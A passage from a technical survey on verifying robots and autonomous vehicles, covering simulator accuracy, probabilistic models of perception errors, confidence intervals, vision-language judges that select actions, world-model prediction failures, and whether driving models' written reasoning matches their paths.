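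Lambertenghi and colleagues write that a simulator can create false confidence by missing failures that would occur in reality, or false alarms by producing failures that wouldn't happen there.

Fremont and colleagues found both false alarms and missed failures when they repeated seven of their simulated tests with a real car and a pedestrian dummy. Of eight real runs of the cases that had failed in simulation, five were unsafe, including one collision, and three were false alarms. Of 15 runs of the cases that had passed, 14 were safe. In the other, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, measured between their centres, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. The simulator was therefore good at picking tests worth running, which is valuable because setting up the track takes eight people half a day.

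The simulation was not accurate enough to prove the car safe. If a real distance never differs from the simulated one by more than some amount δ, a simulated margin larger than δ guarantees that the car will pass the real test. In the failed case, the simulated margin was 3.35 metres, but the real distance was 3.91 metres shorter than the simulated one. Real runs of the same test also varied. In one case, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs, partly because somebody had to start the dummy by hand.

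The recordings helped to explain the six unsafe runs. In one, the car collided with the dummy because it failed to detect it for at least a second. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around it. Planning failed in the remaining four, often because the car kept switching between yielding and overtaking. The driving software dates from 2019, so these runs are weak evidence about today's cars.

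More recently, Hickok ran five controllers both in simulation and on the real arm. None had trained on data from that arm. The simulator overestimated every controller's success rate, by 9 to 31 percentage points, but ranked the controllers in the same order as the real tests. Five controllers can be ranked in 120 different orders, so the match is unlikely to be luck. An engineer could reasonably use such a simulator to choose between two controllers, but not to promise a customer a success rate.

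A simulator that ranks policies well in one setup won't necessarily do so in another. Hickok cites a study in which SIMPLER, a well-known simulator for robot policies, ranked five policies quite differently from how they ranked in 1,115 real runs.

Hickok's simulator, like many others, also pauses while the LLM computes its next action. In a hospital, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 7 metres if the LLM takes five seconds to respond. A simulation that pauses can't reveal problems caused by this delay, even if its physics is realistic.

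Whether a simulator is good enough therefore depends on what it is used to test. Practitioners in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said that a simulator adequate for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception, because shadows, reflections and materials are hard to reproduce. One remedy is to replace parts of the simulation with real hardware. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared pure simulation, a real vehicle connected to a simulation, and mixed reality, which combines physical driving with virtual elements. Mixed reality best reproduced the failures seen in real driving.

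A test that uses real parts can still give the wrong result, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out. Only 61 of the 235 studies they reviewed reported more than one kind of measurement, such as how well both the sensor data and the car's behaviour matched reality. It is often unclear whether a difference in the images would change a test's result.

Engineers can also measure the gap between simulation and reality and correct for it. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines many simulated runs with a few real ones, using a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the method takes the average simulated result and adds the average difference between real and simulated results on tests run in both. If a robot succeeds in 80% of 10,000 simulated runs, but its success rate is 20 percentage points lower in reality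 on 40 paired tests, the estimate is 60%. The paper's method also gives a valid confidence interval for the real success rate, which simulated runs alone can't provide.

This works well for success rates but much less well for rare accidents. Even if all 40 pairs agree, the simulator could still be wrong in up to about 7.5% of cases, by the 3/n rule.

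## Including perception errors in the model

The model checker missed the case where the robot drives at the nurse behind the trolley because the controller in the model always read the corridor's true state. An engineer can add perception errors to the model by measuring how often the camera and neural network misjudge the corridor, then using those frequencies in a probabilistic model checker. This avoids having to describe exactly how they turn light from a corridor into the word "clear", which nobody can do.

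### From test images to a Markov chain

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and the network with a map α from true states to probabilities:

α(s, s′) = the probability that the network reports s′ when the true state is s

For the corridor, α has two rows. If somebody is there, the network might report "occupied" with probability 0.98 and "clear" with probability 0.02, an error that endangers people. If nobody is there, it might report "clear" with probability 0.95 and "occupied" with probability 0.05, an error that delays parcels.

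To estimate α, the engineer runs the network on labelled images and counts how often each true state leads to each reported state. The table of counts is called a confusion matrix, and dividing each count by its row total gives the probabilities. A simulator can supply the labelled images, but any lack of realism in them makes the estimate of α less accurate.

The case study is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses each camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the distance into five ranges and the heading into three, then tested the network on 11,108 images. These are the counts for heading, where "straight" means within about 12 degrees of the line.

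| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

In each cycle of the model, α supplies a reported position and heading, the controller chooses to go straight, left or right, and a simple model of the aircraft gives the next true state. Only α involves chance, so the result is a Markov chain. PRISM then computes the probability that the aircraft ends up more than 8 metres from the line or more than 35 degrees off course.

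The first two moves can be worked out by hand from the published probabilities. The aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight ahead. It continues straight with probability 61%, turns left with probability 12% and turns right with probability 27%. The unnecessary right turns are common because the network so often reports that the aircraft is pointing left. After a right turn, the aircraft is to the right of the line and pointing right. A second right turn, which the controller makes with probability 3.7%, would put it more than 35 degrees off course. The probability of failing this way within two moves is therefore 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%. Starting with a left turn instead adds almost nothing to the probability of failure.

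PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds for a run of 30 steps. The size of α depends on the number of states, not on the number of parameters in the network, so the method also works for networks that are far too large to verify directly.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard, which rejects images that the network is likely to misread. Using 5,554 other images, they looked for patterns in the network's internal values that occurred only when its estimate was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One such pattern covered 755 images. If an image matches one of these patterns, the system takes another picture, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts. The guard accepted 82.1% of the 11,108 images. On those, the network reported the right heading range 76% of the time, up from 70%, and the right distance range 66%, up from 62%. When the model uses the probabilities measured with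 the guard, the chance of turning too far within two moves falls from about 1% to 0.4%.

In the model, taking another picture uses no time, and each new picture has the same 82.1% chance of passing. The probability of ten rejections in a row is therefore 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. On a real taxiway, a dirty lens could spoil all ten pictures, so the system would probably abort much more often.

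The entries of α are also estimates. The network never output "right" when the aircraft was pointing left, but that is based on 2,101 images, so by the 3/n rule the true rate could be as high as 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues used another tool to calculate 95% to 99% confidence intervals for the probability of failure. Within a two-hour limit, it could handle only four steps, even after they removed the transitions that never occurred in the data. In a smaller case that the tool could analyse with and without those transitions, removing them made very little difference.

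More images would narrow these intervals. They would not help with a different assumption, that the network's errors on successive images are independent.

### Two looks at the corridor

Suppose a person is in the hospital corridor on 30% of the robot's arrivals, and a single look misses them 2% of the time. The robot looks twice and enters only if both looks show a clear corridor. Otherwise it takes a longer route. The person stays in the corridor between the two looks.

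If the errors are independent, the probability of a wrongful entry is

0.3 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00012 per arrival.

If they are fully correlated, the second look misses everybody whom the first look missed, and the probability is

0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 per arrival,

which is fifty times higher. For a robot that makes 50 deliveries a day, this is the difference between one wrongful entry every five and a half months and one every three or four days. Both robots have the same confusion matrix, so the matrix can't show which of them the hospital has bought.

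The missing number is *c*, the probability that the second look misses a person the first look missed. The general formula is 0.3 × 0.02 × *c*, where *c* is 0.02 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are fully correlated. Estimating *c* takes a lot of data, because a thousand test images of occupied corridors contain only about 20 misses, and the engineer needs a second image of each of those scenes.

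Real detectors make both kinds of error. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) examines detectors that lose an object for one frame and find it again in the next. Checking the next frame corrects these errors. But *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) calls the usual assumption that detections are independent unrealistic for detectors that process many frames in quick succession, because nearby detections are highly correlated.

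Correlation between perception errors over time matters for driving. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle. Detecting that vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a rate of about 75%. The length of the periods without any detection had a much larger effect.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car whose tracking program forgets an object after nine missed frames in a row. Five more misses lead to a crash with a stopped car. If the detector missed 20% of frames independently, the probability of missing all 14 frames in a given series would be 0.2¹⁴, or less than 2 in 10 billion. But glare could cause all 14 misses by hiding the stopped car. A safety argument therefore has to connect the error rate for single frames to the rate of dangerous sequences.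 According to *The missing link* (2021), that connection can differ between conditions, such as when rain or snow interferes with the sensor.

An engineer can include some of this correlation by adding its cause to the state. Suppose that in 1% of occupied arrivals the person is behind a trolley and the camera misses them every time. In the other 99%, each look independently misses the person 1.01% of the time, so the overall miss rate is still 2%. The robot now enters wrongly with a probability of

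0.3 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0101²) ≈ 0.003.

The second look only halves the risk, because it doesn't help when the trolley blocks the robot's view. To see behind the trolley, the robot would have to take its second look from a different position.

### Intervals instead of single probabilities

A miss rate of 2% is also an average over all distances, and a detector usually finds a nearby object more easily than a distant one. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) accounts for both this variation and the limited number of test images. The model checker receives an interval for each detection probability and computes the lowest and highest probabilities of safety that values within those intervals could produce.

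Their example is a car that should brake for a stationary obstacle. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and count how often the detector finds the obstacle in each bin. From these counts they calculate Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are conservative confidence intervals for a proportion. They then fit a smooth curve to all the data by logistic regression and extend each interval at both ends by the amount the curve changes within the bin.

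In one of their tests, the true detection probability at a distance of *x* metres is known:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.1(x − 35)))

The curve falls from 62% at 30 metres to 38% at 40 metres. For a bin covering that range, the counts might give an interval of 47% to 53%. Extending this interval at each end by the curve's change across the bin, about 24 percentage points, gives about 23% to 77%. Narrower bins need a smaller extension, but they contain fewer images, which makes the original intervals wider.

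The guarantee applies to all the bins together. For 95% confidence with ten bins, each bin's interval needs a confidence level of 99.5%, because ten error probabilities of 0.5% add up to at most 5%. The theorem then states that, with at least 95% confidence,

P_min ≤ P(the car stays safe) ≤ P_max,

where P_min and P_max are the model checker's two results. This requires a model of the car's braking and motion that includes everything the real car might do. The real detection probability must also vary within each bin by no more than the fitted curve does. Cleaveland and colleagues found that this largely held in their tests, but they leave a theoretical investigation to future work.

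They tested the method with the object detector YOLO11 in the Carla simulator. They built the model from 181,000 images collected during 500 approaches at a constant speed. In another 500 runs, the car had to brake from 20 metres per second with the obstacle 50 metres away. It crashed in 330 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 70% for the crash rate. The method's results contained this whole interval at every bin width tried. An earlier method that used a single detection rate per bin never contained it, and intervals without the extension did so only for narrow bins.

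This is good evidence that the extension is needed, though Cleaveland and colleagues don't state the confidence level they used. Testing on a system that crashes in two-thirds of its runs also gives little evidence of how the method handles rare failures. The method can also produce a range that contains the true value but is too wide to use, as it did in their test with the known curve when the bins were wide.

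The intervals don't account for dependence between successive frames either. The proof gives each frame a detection probability that depends on the car's current state, regardless of whether the detector missed the previous frame. The 181,000 images came from only 500 runs, about 360 images per run, so many of them must be nearly identical. Clopper–Pearson intervals assume independent observations, so these are probably too narrow before the extension.

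### Separate models for light and dark

When a persistent condition such as darkness causes the errors, an engineer can build a separate α for that condition. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) did this for TaxiNet in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. TaxiNet recognised the heading in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They calculated the probability of failure over two periods of 20 steps. The table shows the highest probability of failure for any aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and pointing straight.

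| Lighting | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One α for all images | 30.7% |

The overall figure for all images is about ten times too high for a bright day and much too low for a dark one. Using it assumes that the lighting changes at random at every step, but in reality darkness lasts for many steps.

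Nobody knows the weather in advance, so Watson and colleagues also derived a bound for any sequence of conditions. Suppose that whenever the aircraft's possible starting positions satisfy some condition, a period of either kind ends in failure with probability at most ε. Suppose also that if there is no failure, the condition holds again at the end. Then over *k* periods in any order,

P(failure) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

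For bright periods alone, they proved this with ε = 0.01, so the bound is 9.6% after ten periods and 63% after a hundred. For any mixture of bright and dark periods, ε is 0.306, and the bound is 52% after two periods. These results have no confidence level, because each α consists of single estimates. Watson and colleagues advise caution about the exact values, since the models are highly simplified.

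Comparing conditions is more useful. In a second study, Watson and colleagues modelled a small race car with a laser scanner and treated each type of track segment as a condition. Under a similar starting condition, the highest probability of failure was 6.9% for four right turns and 33.8% for four left turns. They suggest that a designer might accept this car on a clockwise track but should improve it before using it on an anticlockwise one.

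The engineer has to know which conditions matter and have images of each. The method also assumes that conditions change suddenly, so it doesn't cover a gradual change such as dusk.

### Checking the model in a new environment

Suppose the hospital buys the robot after tests in a different building. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check whether the guarantee from those tests still applies. Like Cleaveland and colleagues, Peper, Miao and colleagues build an interval model from data. The guarantee for the original environment has two levels, such as "with 95% confidence in the data, a run is safe with probability at least 69%".

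They then collect new data and count how often the perception system reports each estimate in each state. From these counts, they use Bayesian statistics to calculate a distribution over the new environment's possible error probabilities. The conformance confidence is the share of this distribution that lies within the old intervals. If it is 70% for the whole model, the new guarantee is that, with 70% confidence, a run in the new environment is safe with probability at least 69%.

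In the first experiment, a simulated agent moved towards a target whose position it could only estimate. At 95% confidence, the lower bounds on its probability of success ranged from 69% for the farthest starting point to 84% for the nearest. Validation used four datasets from an unchanged environment and ten from environments that shifted the position estimates in one direction.

| Environment | Actual success rate | Conformance confidence |
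|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (4 datasets) | 100% | 65% to 78% |
| Shifted (10 datasets) | 2.5% to 50.5% | 0% |

The method separates the two groups perfectly, but these are easy cases. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they couldn't be certain whether the old model still applied. Hospital staff would soon notice a robot that fails half the time, so they would most need help with the smaller shifts.

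Another problem is that the confidence figures in the table are medians over the states, which Peper and colleagues chose because some states had very little data. The theorem requires the chance that the probabilities in every state lie within their intervals at the same time, because the old bound applies only when they all do. This chance can't be higher than the lowest figure for any single state, which can be far below the median.

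The lower bound also depends on how finely the engineer divides the space. In a separate comparison, it rose from 3.6% to 99.98% when the width of each square fell from 1.0 to 0.5 units. A low bound may therefore reflect a coarse model instead of a dangerous robot.

In the second experiment, a network used images to estimate the position of a car that has to reach the top of a hill. The reported bound was 99.91%, but the two starting points given for this result are close to the top, with the car already moving at or near its maximum speed.

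### Requirements without probabilities

An engineer who has no representative images can instead state what perception must achieve. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes perception contracts, which limit how far an estimate may differ from the true value. In this form of assume-guarantee reasoning, the engineer proves that the system is safe if perception satisfies the contract, then separately tests whether it does.

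For the corridor, one possible contract is that the camera never misses the same person twice in a row. Under this contract, the two-look robot never enters while the person is there, and proving this doesn't require knowing the miss rate. It is harder to show that the camera keeps to the contract. Mitra and colleagues point out that a program can't prove this by analysing the network, because the contract refers to the true state of the world, which isn't available to the network, so the evidence has to come from data. Contracts can also show the conditions in which a system is safe to use, and one study used them to find suitable ranges of ambient light and sun angle for automated landing.

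In *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions*, Dinh and Holvoet write such assumptions in LTL and check whether they imply the safety rule. Their assumptions for a drone that inspects pylons are about numbers such as altitude. The model includes the code that turns these numbers into labels such as "battery low", so the check can also find a badly chosen threshold. If the model used a confusion matrix of labels instead, that code would be hidden inside α.

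Another option is to train a second network to imitate the sensor. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes a method that computes limits on every observation this second network can produce, and then on the resulting actions and movements. As with a simulator, the result depends on how accurately the network imitates the sensor.

### When a vision-language model does the perceiving

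Many newer robots use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes an image and a question and returns a text answer. If the robot asks whether anybody is in the corridor and accepts only "yes" or "no", the engineer can build α as before. As with the LLM policies, the result also depends on the prompt and the parser.

Open-ended answers are harder to model. A VLM might describe the scene as "a long corridor with a linen trolley on the left", without mentioning people. If the parser takes this to mean that the corridor is clear, it will miss any person the VLM leaves out. Since there are too many possible descriptions to give each its own column in the confusion matrix, the matrix can have one for each proposition in the plan, with "not mentioned" as a separate value. The engineer then measures the errors from the image to the proposition, including those of the parser.

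For this to work, the planner must receive only those propositions. If an LLM planner receives the whole description, it might act on a remark that a nurse seems to be leaving. α doesn't include that remark, so the Markov chain would no longer describe the robot's behavior.

A model checker can also analyse the text itself, token by token, as it did for LLM outputs. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) describes a version that limits the error from leaving out unlikely continuations. Such a method could give the probability that a VLM writes "clear" for a particular image, but it couldn't show whether the corridor is clear.

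That requires the VLM's confidence to match how often it is right. *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns confidence scores into sets of possible answers with a known error rate. In a simple version for the corridor, the engineer records one minus the VLM's confidence in the correct answer for each of 99 labelled images. For an error rate of 5%, the limit is the 95th smallest of these values. If that value is 0.85, the set for a new image contains every answer with a confidence of at least 0.15. If the VLM gives "clear" 0.9 and "occupied" 0.1, only "clear" remains. If it gives them 0.8 and 0.2, both remain, and the answer is too uncertain for the robot to enter.

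If the new images come from the same distribution as the old ones, the set contains the correct answer at least 95% of the time, averaged over all images. The errors in the remaining 5% could all be missed people. Since the corridor is occupied in 30% of images, the robot could then miss people in 5/30, or one in six, of those images. The engineer can avoid this by calibrating separately on images of occupied corridors.

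The same paper separates uncertainty about the scene from uncertainty about the decision. This is useful because another look may reveal the nurse but won't fix a bad plan. When uncertainty about the scene is high, the system gathers more observations before it acts. *Foundation Models for Logistics* (2025) describes a check on the user's request instead. The agent sends a goal to the planner only if its confidence that the user meant that goal is high enough.

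A planner can also use the probabilities directly. In *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026), a VLM estimates which facts are true, and the planner looks for a plan that accounts for the remaining uncertainty. One of the tasks is to bring a hidden bowl to a sink. The approach has guarantees of correctness and safety under certain conditions, including one on the VLM's accuracy.

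Correlated errors can mislead a planner of this kind too. In the corridor example, the probability that somebody is there falls from 30% to 0.9% after one clear look. If the planner treats a second clear look as independent, the probability falls to 0.02%. But if the camera misses people only when something hides them, as the trolley hides the nurse, and they stay hidden for both looks, the second look adds no information. The true probability is still about 0.9%, roughly fifty times what the planner calculates when it sends the robot in.

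## Testing whether actions carry out the stated plan

Even when a robot sees the scene correctly and has a good plan, its arm may not carry out the plan. Some vision-language-action models write down each step before they move, so a tester can compare the written step with the movement. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that has to put a can of alphabet soup and some butter in a basket. The model correctly writes that it needs to pick up the soup, but the arm grasps the cream cheese.

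Any check of the text alone will pass this plan. The mismatch is possible because training penalises such a model for words that differ from the recorded plan and for movements that differ from the recorded ones, but not for movements that fail to do what its words describe.

### The alignment objective

Wu and colleagues define the missing penalty. Let ℓ be the step that the model has just written, such as "pick up the soup". The model then acts from time t to time t + H, and the robot receives the observations o_t to o_{t+H}. The alignment loss is

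L = −E[R(o_t, …, o_{t+H}, ℓ)].

R measures how well the observations match the written step. E is the average over the model's random choice of actions and the world's random responses to them. If R is 1 when the arm has carried out the step and 0 otherwise, the loss is minus the probability of carrying it out. A model that picks up the soup in 70% of attempts has a loss of −0.7, and the lowest possible loss is −1.

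The loss is hard to minimise directly. Training would need to trace how a small change in a movement changes the outcome, which is difficult when objects touch each other. Nobody has a formula for R that covers every sentence the model might write, either. Wu and colleagues therefore leave the model unchanged and choose among its attempts while it runs.

### Trying ten attempts and choosing one

The SEAL method starts each time the model has written a new step. The model proposes ten action sequences for that step, and ten copies of the simulator run them in parallel. Each movement depends on the latest camera image, so the model and the simulator alternate until the model signals that it is ready to write another step.

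GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, then judges each result using the written step, an image from the start of the task and two images from the end of the attempt, one from a fixed camera and one from the robot's wrist. It outputs yes or no. The system executes the first sequence that gets a yes rather than looking for the best of the ten, because a yes-or-no score can't rank two sequences that both pass.

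The judge sees only how an attempt ended, so it can't check a rule that must hold throughout, such as keeping the gripper away from a hot stove.

Wu and colleagues tested SEAL on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, with 50 trials per task. The table shows success rates after training on the largest of three datasets. All the systems in it build on π₀, an existing vision-language-action model. Like SEAL, V-GPS chooses among sampled actions, but it ranks short pieces of movement by a learned score instead of comparing outcomes with a written step.

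| Tasks | π₀, no written plan | π₀ with V-GPS | π₀ with written plan | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 85% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Instructions reworded | 73% | 71% | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 72% | 81% | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects in the scene changed | 84% | 83% | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | 28% | 23% | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of known skills | 16% | 16% | 38% | 53% |

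On the familiar tasks, the gain from checking is 8 percentage points. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on the smallest dataset, its written plans for these tasks were always correct, and most failures came from the movements.

Wu and colleagues report a gain of up to 15% over earlier work on the new combinations. That figure is the 15-point difference between SEAL and the same model with no check. SEAL beats V-GPS by 37 points, but 22 of those points come from having the model write a plan, and the check adds the other 15.

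Checking didn't help everywhere. With the smallest dataset, SEAL succeeded in 16% of trials on new combinations and the unchecked model in 18%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in 100 trials. Two tasks in the largest dataset are more informative. The unchecked model put the milk and the tomato sauce in the basket in 2% of trials, and the milk and the butter in none. SEAL succeeded in only 4% of trials on each task because it can only select from what the model generates, and almost nothing the model generated here worked.

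### What the judge's mistakes do

Suppose a proposed sequence carries out the step with probability *p*. The judge accepts a good sequence with probability *a* and a bad one with probability *b*. If the attempts are independent, the first accepted sequence is a good one with probability

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

With *p* = 0.3, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, this is 0.27/0.34, or about 79%, a large improvement on 30%. With *p* = 0.01, it is only 8%, because there are so many bad sequences for the judge to accept by mistake.

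The formula doesn't include the number of attempts. Sampling more sequences makes the judge more likely to accept one, but doesn't make an accepted sequence more likely to be good. This fits Wu and colleagues' results. When they went from one sequence to ten, success on the new combinations rose by 15 points, but with diminishing returns that they attribute partly to the judge's errors and partly to the quality of the proposals.

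They don't report *a* or *b* for GPT-4o, but they mention that it had trouble telling whether the gripper was touching an object and did worse when one object hid another. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) measured this kind of judgement on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources, most of them with real robots. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. GPT-4o scored 0.69, and the best of 13 models, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. On assembly tasks, where success depends on contact between parts, no model exceeded 0.60.

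If GPT-4o were equally accurate on successful and failed attempts, 0.69 would mean *a* = 0.69 and *b* = 0.31. With *p* = 0.3, the accepted sequence would be good only 49% of the time. GPT-4o probably did better in SEAL, where the images come from a single, uncluttered simulator and the prompt specifies what to look for. But Navasardyan and colleagues also found that the models tend to answer "success" when the evidence is unclear. This bias is worse for choosing actions than the opposite one, because it raises *b*. Longer reasoning didn't remove it, but cropping the image to the part needed to judge the outcome raised the best model's score by about two points.

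Newer general models may be better, and a judge trained for one robot can be much better. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2% for a judge tested on 268 new recordings of the robot arm it was built for, at 0.26 seconds per recording. That doesn't show how well the judge would work on another arm. In *FailBench*, the judges trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than nearly all the general-purpose models.

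These checks also take time. GPT-4o took 7 to 10 seconds per answer in SEAL. Wu and colleagues report an average of 347 milliseconds per time step with ten sequences and 147 with one, but these averages spread the time for each answer over the many small movements in each step of the plan. A real arm would have to stop and wait for the judge before each new step of the plan.

### From a perfect copy to a learned predictor

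SEAL's simulators are exact copies of the world the robot works in. When the judge accepts a sequence, the system sets all ten copies to the state in which that attempt ended and continues from there. The accepted attempt is therefore the execution, so the prediction can't be wrong. The experiments show how much a judge can gain from perfect predictions, but they don't test cases where the simulator is wrong, such as when the soup can is heavier than in the simulation.

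A real robot can't copy the world or undo an attempt. Wu and colleagues suggest replacing the simulator with a detailed digital model of the scene or with a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what the cameras will show after a given series of actions. *Ctrl-World* (2025) writes such a model as

o_{t+1}, …, o_{t+H} ~ W(· | o_t, A_t),

where A_t is a short series of actions and W gives a probability distribution over the images that follow. The robot's model receives the last predicted image and chooses its next actions from it, so a whole attempt can take place without any real movement. *From Foresight to Forethought* (2025), a forerunner of SEAL, already divided the work this way, with a world model to predict and a vision-language model to judge.

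World models tend to predict success even when an action fails. If a robot's gripper closes beside a cup instead of around it, the predicted video may still show the cup rising. *ProWorld* (2026) calls this an interaction hallucination. One likely reason is that these models learn mostly from successful demonstrations, in which the object usually rises after the gripper closes.

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful action sequences, for example by loosening the grip or letting go too early, and executed them to see which ones failed. One released world model, which also predicts a value for how well an attempt will go, rated 79% of 484 failed sequences above the midpoint of its scale. Its values separated failures from successes no better than chance. In tests on a real robot arm, a video-prediction model produced images closer to a successful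 ending than to the actual failure in 13 of 15 failed attempts, and in all 15 in a second test.

This would make the selection little better than picking at random, even with a perfect judge. Suppose the world model makes every good sequence look successful, and four out of five bad ones too. Then *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.8, and with *p* = 0.3 the accepted sequence is good with probability 0.3/0.86, or 35%, compared with 30% for a random pick. The judge can also make errors. In *RoboWorld* (2026), it gave high scores to predicted videos in which the scene had hardly changed.

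Training on failures helps. After Xu and colleagues retrained the first model on altered sequences with known outcomes, the share of failures it overrated fell from 79% to 30%, though the share of successes it underrated rose from 31% to 38%. In the two tests on the real arm, the retrained video model still made 6 and 4 of the 15 failures look like successes.

A world model can rank robot policies correctly without being able to predict which individual attempts will work. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a world model predicted 90 attempts by each of six policies, with GPT-5 as the judge, and the predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict the less encouraging results above, because errors on individual attempts can cancel out in a success rate, whereas SEAL requires predicting which of ten similar attempts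 from the same starting point will work.

Agreement on success rates can also hide errors about failure. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared seven world models with conventional simulators and a real humanoid robot. They looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving an object, that made a policy's success rate drop in the simulator. In one of the two simulators, 95.2% of the world models' predictions understated the drop. An engineer using these models to find out when a robot becomes unreliable would usually overestimate what it can handle.

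A system should be able to decline to act when its choice is unreliable. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) uses a learned world model to predict the outcomes of possible action sequences and a vision-language model to describe them. It adds the option "none of the above", then applies conformal prediction, the method described earlier for uncertain images, to select a set of acceptable options. If the set contains one sequence, the robot executes it. If it contains several options, the robot asks the user what they meant, and if it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to correct its movements. In ambiguous situations, this improved performance by 30% over methods without calibration. However, the guarantee covers the choice of description, not whether the description is true. If the world model predicts a lift, "the robot lifts the cup" may be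 the right choice for the task, but the robot may still fail to lift the cup.

### Training a model to do what it writes

Developers can also reward agreement between plan and action during training, which avoids the delay and the need for a predictor. Cao, Che and colleagues (2025) did this in *Alpamayo-R1* for a driving model that writes a short reason and then outputs a path for the next few seconds. A program converts the path into simple manoeuvres such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate". It then works out the intended manoeuvre from the text and gives a reward of 1 if the two match in both speed and steering. The reward is 0 if they don't match or if the program can't interpret the text.

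The table shows results for a small version of the model. A separate AI model graded the reasoning from 0 to 5. A close encounter means a near miss or worse with another road user.

| Training | Reasoning grade | Agreement of text and path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for good reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus reward for agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
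| Plus reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the reasoning improved the text but reduced its agreement with the actions, so judging such a model by its explanations can be misleading. The result in the third row is less surprising, because the training rewarded the same kind of match that the score measures.

Similar training works for robot arms. In *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), the gripper did what the text specified in 91.8% of cases after training for agreement, up from 69.8%, and the average position error fell from 0.40 to 0.17 centimetres.

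An independent test of the driving models gave a much worse result. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) took scenes in which a model's written plan was to move left or right, and checked whether its path ended on that side. The path matched the plan in 59 of 121 scenes for Alpamayo-R1 and in 71 of 155 for its successor, Alpamayo-1.5, about the rate expected by chance. For another model, AutoVLA, it matched in 187 of 202.

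The Alpamayo scores may understate how often the models' paths match their text. The text often describes a "nudge" left or right around an obstacle, which Cao and colleagues define as a temporary shift. A car that has nudged left and returned to its lane may end on either side of its starting line, so the end of the path is a poor test of whether it nudged. The version of Alpamayo-R1 that Manalu and colleagues tested also hadn't received the training with rewards, though Alpamayo-1.5 had received further training of this kind. Manalu and colleagues still found clear mismatches. When they erased an obstacle from the images in one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from "nudge right" to "nudge left", but its path stayed almost the same.

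### Agreement without influence

AutoVLA's text and path could agree because both follow from the same images and route instructions, so its good score doesn't show that the text controls the car. To test whether it does, Manalu and colleagues kept the images fixed, replaced the decision in the text with a different one and let the model finish. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, since any change of wording can shift the path a little.

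On one set of scenes, altering the decision moved AutoVLA's path by an average of 0.26 metres, compared with 0.67 metres for deleting the text and 2.58 metres for blanking the cameras. AutoVLA's path seems to depend on having some text there, but the content of the text matters little. For Alpamayo-1.5, altering the decision moved the path by 0.64 metres, about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. Alpamayo-1.5's text therefore influences its path more than AutoVLA's does, even though its paths match the text less often on the left-or-right test.

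*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites an earlier experiment that seems to show a stronger link between the text and the path. When researchers disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs, its path deviated 5.3 times more when the text also changed. But a disturbance large enough to change the text could also change the path directly, so this is evidence that the two change together, not that one causes the other.

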